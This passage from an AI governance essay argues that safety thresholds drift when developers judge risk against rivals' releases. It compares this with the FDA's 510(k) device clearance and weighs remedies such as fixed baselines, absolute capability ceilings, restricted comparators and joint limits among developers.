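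These cases show that drift can happen and can injure people, but not how often. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 71% of the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared through 510(k), and 19% involved devices approved through the FDA's stricter process. Far more devices go through 510(k), so these figures don't show that a typical cleared device is riskier. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that 510(k) was not designed to establish whether devices were safe and effective. It recommended replacing 510(k), but did not conclude that the devices already cleared were generally unsafe.

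AI developers have fewer checks against drift than device makers. The FDA reviews each claim of equivalence and can demand more data, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether a rival's model is comparable. AI releases also come much faster. The ASR XL's chain of 95 devices built up over decades, which gave hospitals time to collect evidence on the earlier ones.

In 2016 the FDA moved prolapse mesh implanted through the vagina into its highest risk class, so manufacturers had to prove each product's safety and effectiveness directly rather than by comparison with an earlier product. In 2019 it ordered the remaining products off the market because the companies had not done so.

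### Limiting the drift

One remedy is to choose a fixed reference date. OpenAI already does this in its High threshold for biology, which is based on how much a model helps novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. OpenAI has kept that baseline in its newer legal framework. With a fixed date, a rival's release can't make a model look safer, and small increases become visible once they add up.

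Testing against the 2021 baseline is getting harder because AI is now built into ordinary products such as search engines, and researchers have to keep the control group away from it. A fixed baseline also distinguishes new models less well once nearly all of them exceed the threshold. Developers could report how a new model compares with the 2021 baseline, to show the total change, and with today's models, to show what the latest release adds.

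An absolute ceiling would prevent drift more directly. If the developer in the example could never exceed the original risk by more than 20%, it would have to reject the fourth 5% increase, which would bring the total increase to about 22%. Fable 5's ban on helping with ransomware is similar, since no rival's behaviour can make such help acceptable. However, although developers can count harmful answers, they can't yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe precisely enough to tell whether it has risen by 15% or 25%, so ceilings on specific capabilities are more practical than a ceiling on total risk.

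Regulators could also restrict which models count as comparators, as the EU does when it requires a safe reference model that the company knows well. Developers could then no longer use a rival's careless release to justify weaker safeguards. The drawback is that attackers can still use an unsafe model that the rules ignore. A sensible compromise would exclude poorly protected models when deciding which safeguards to require, but include them when estimating how much harm a restriction would prevent.

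Limits that cover several developers at once address the problem of companies citing one another. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for collective action among leading developers and for government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. In November, Anthropic's chief executive also proposed principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

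Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 Anthropic, acting alone, paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. If its rivals keep releasing similar models, the pause may directly prevent little misuse. But an unreleased model can't become part of another company's baseline, so even a pause by one company may slow the drift in safety thresholds.

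A joint limit could do more if the companies agree on the tests and let an outside party check the results. It would also need to include the developers of the strongest open-weight models. Otherwise, a single model released without safeguards by a non-member would give every member a reason to ask for an exception.
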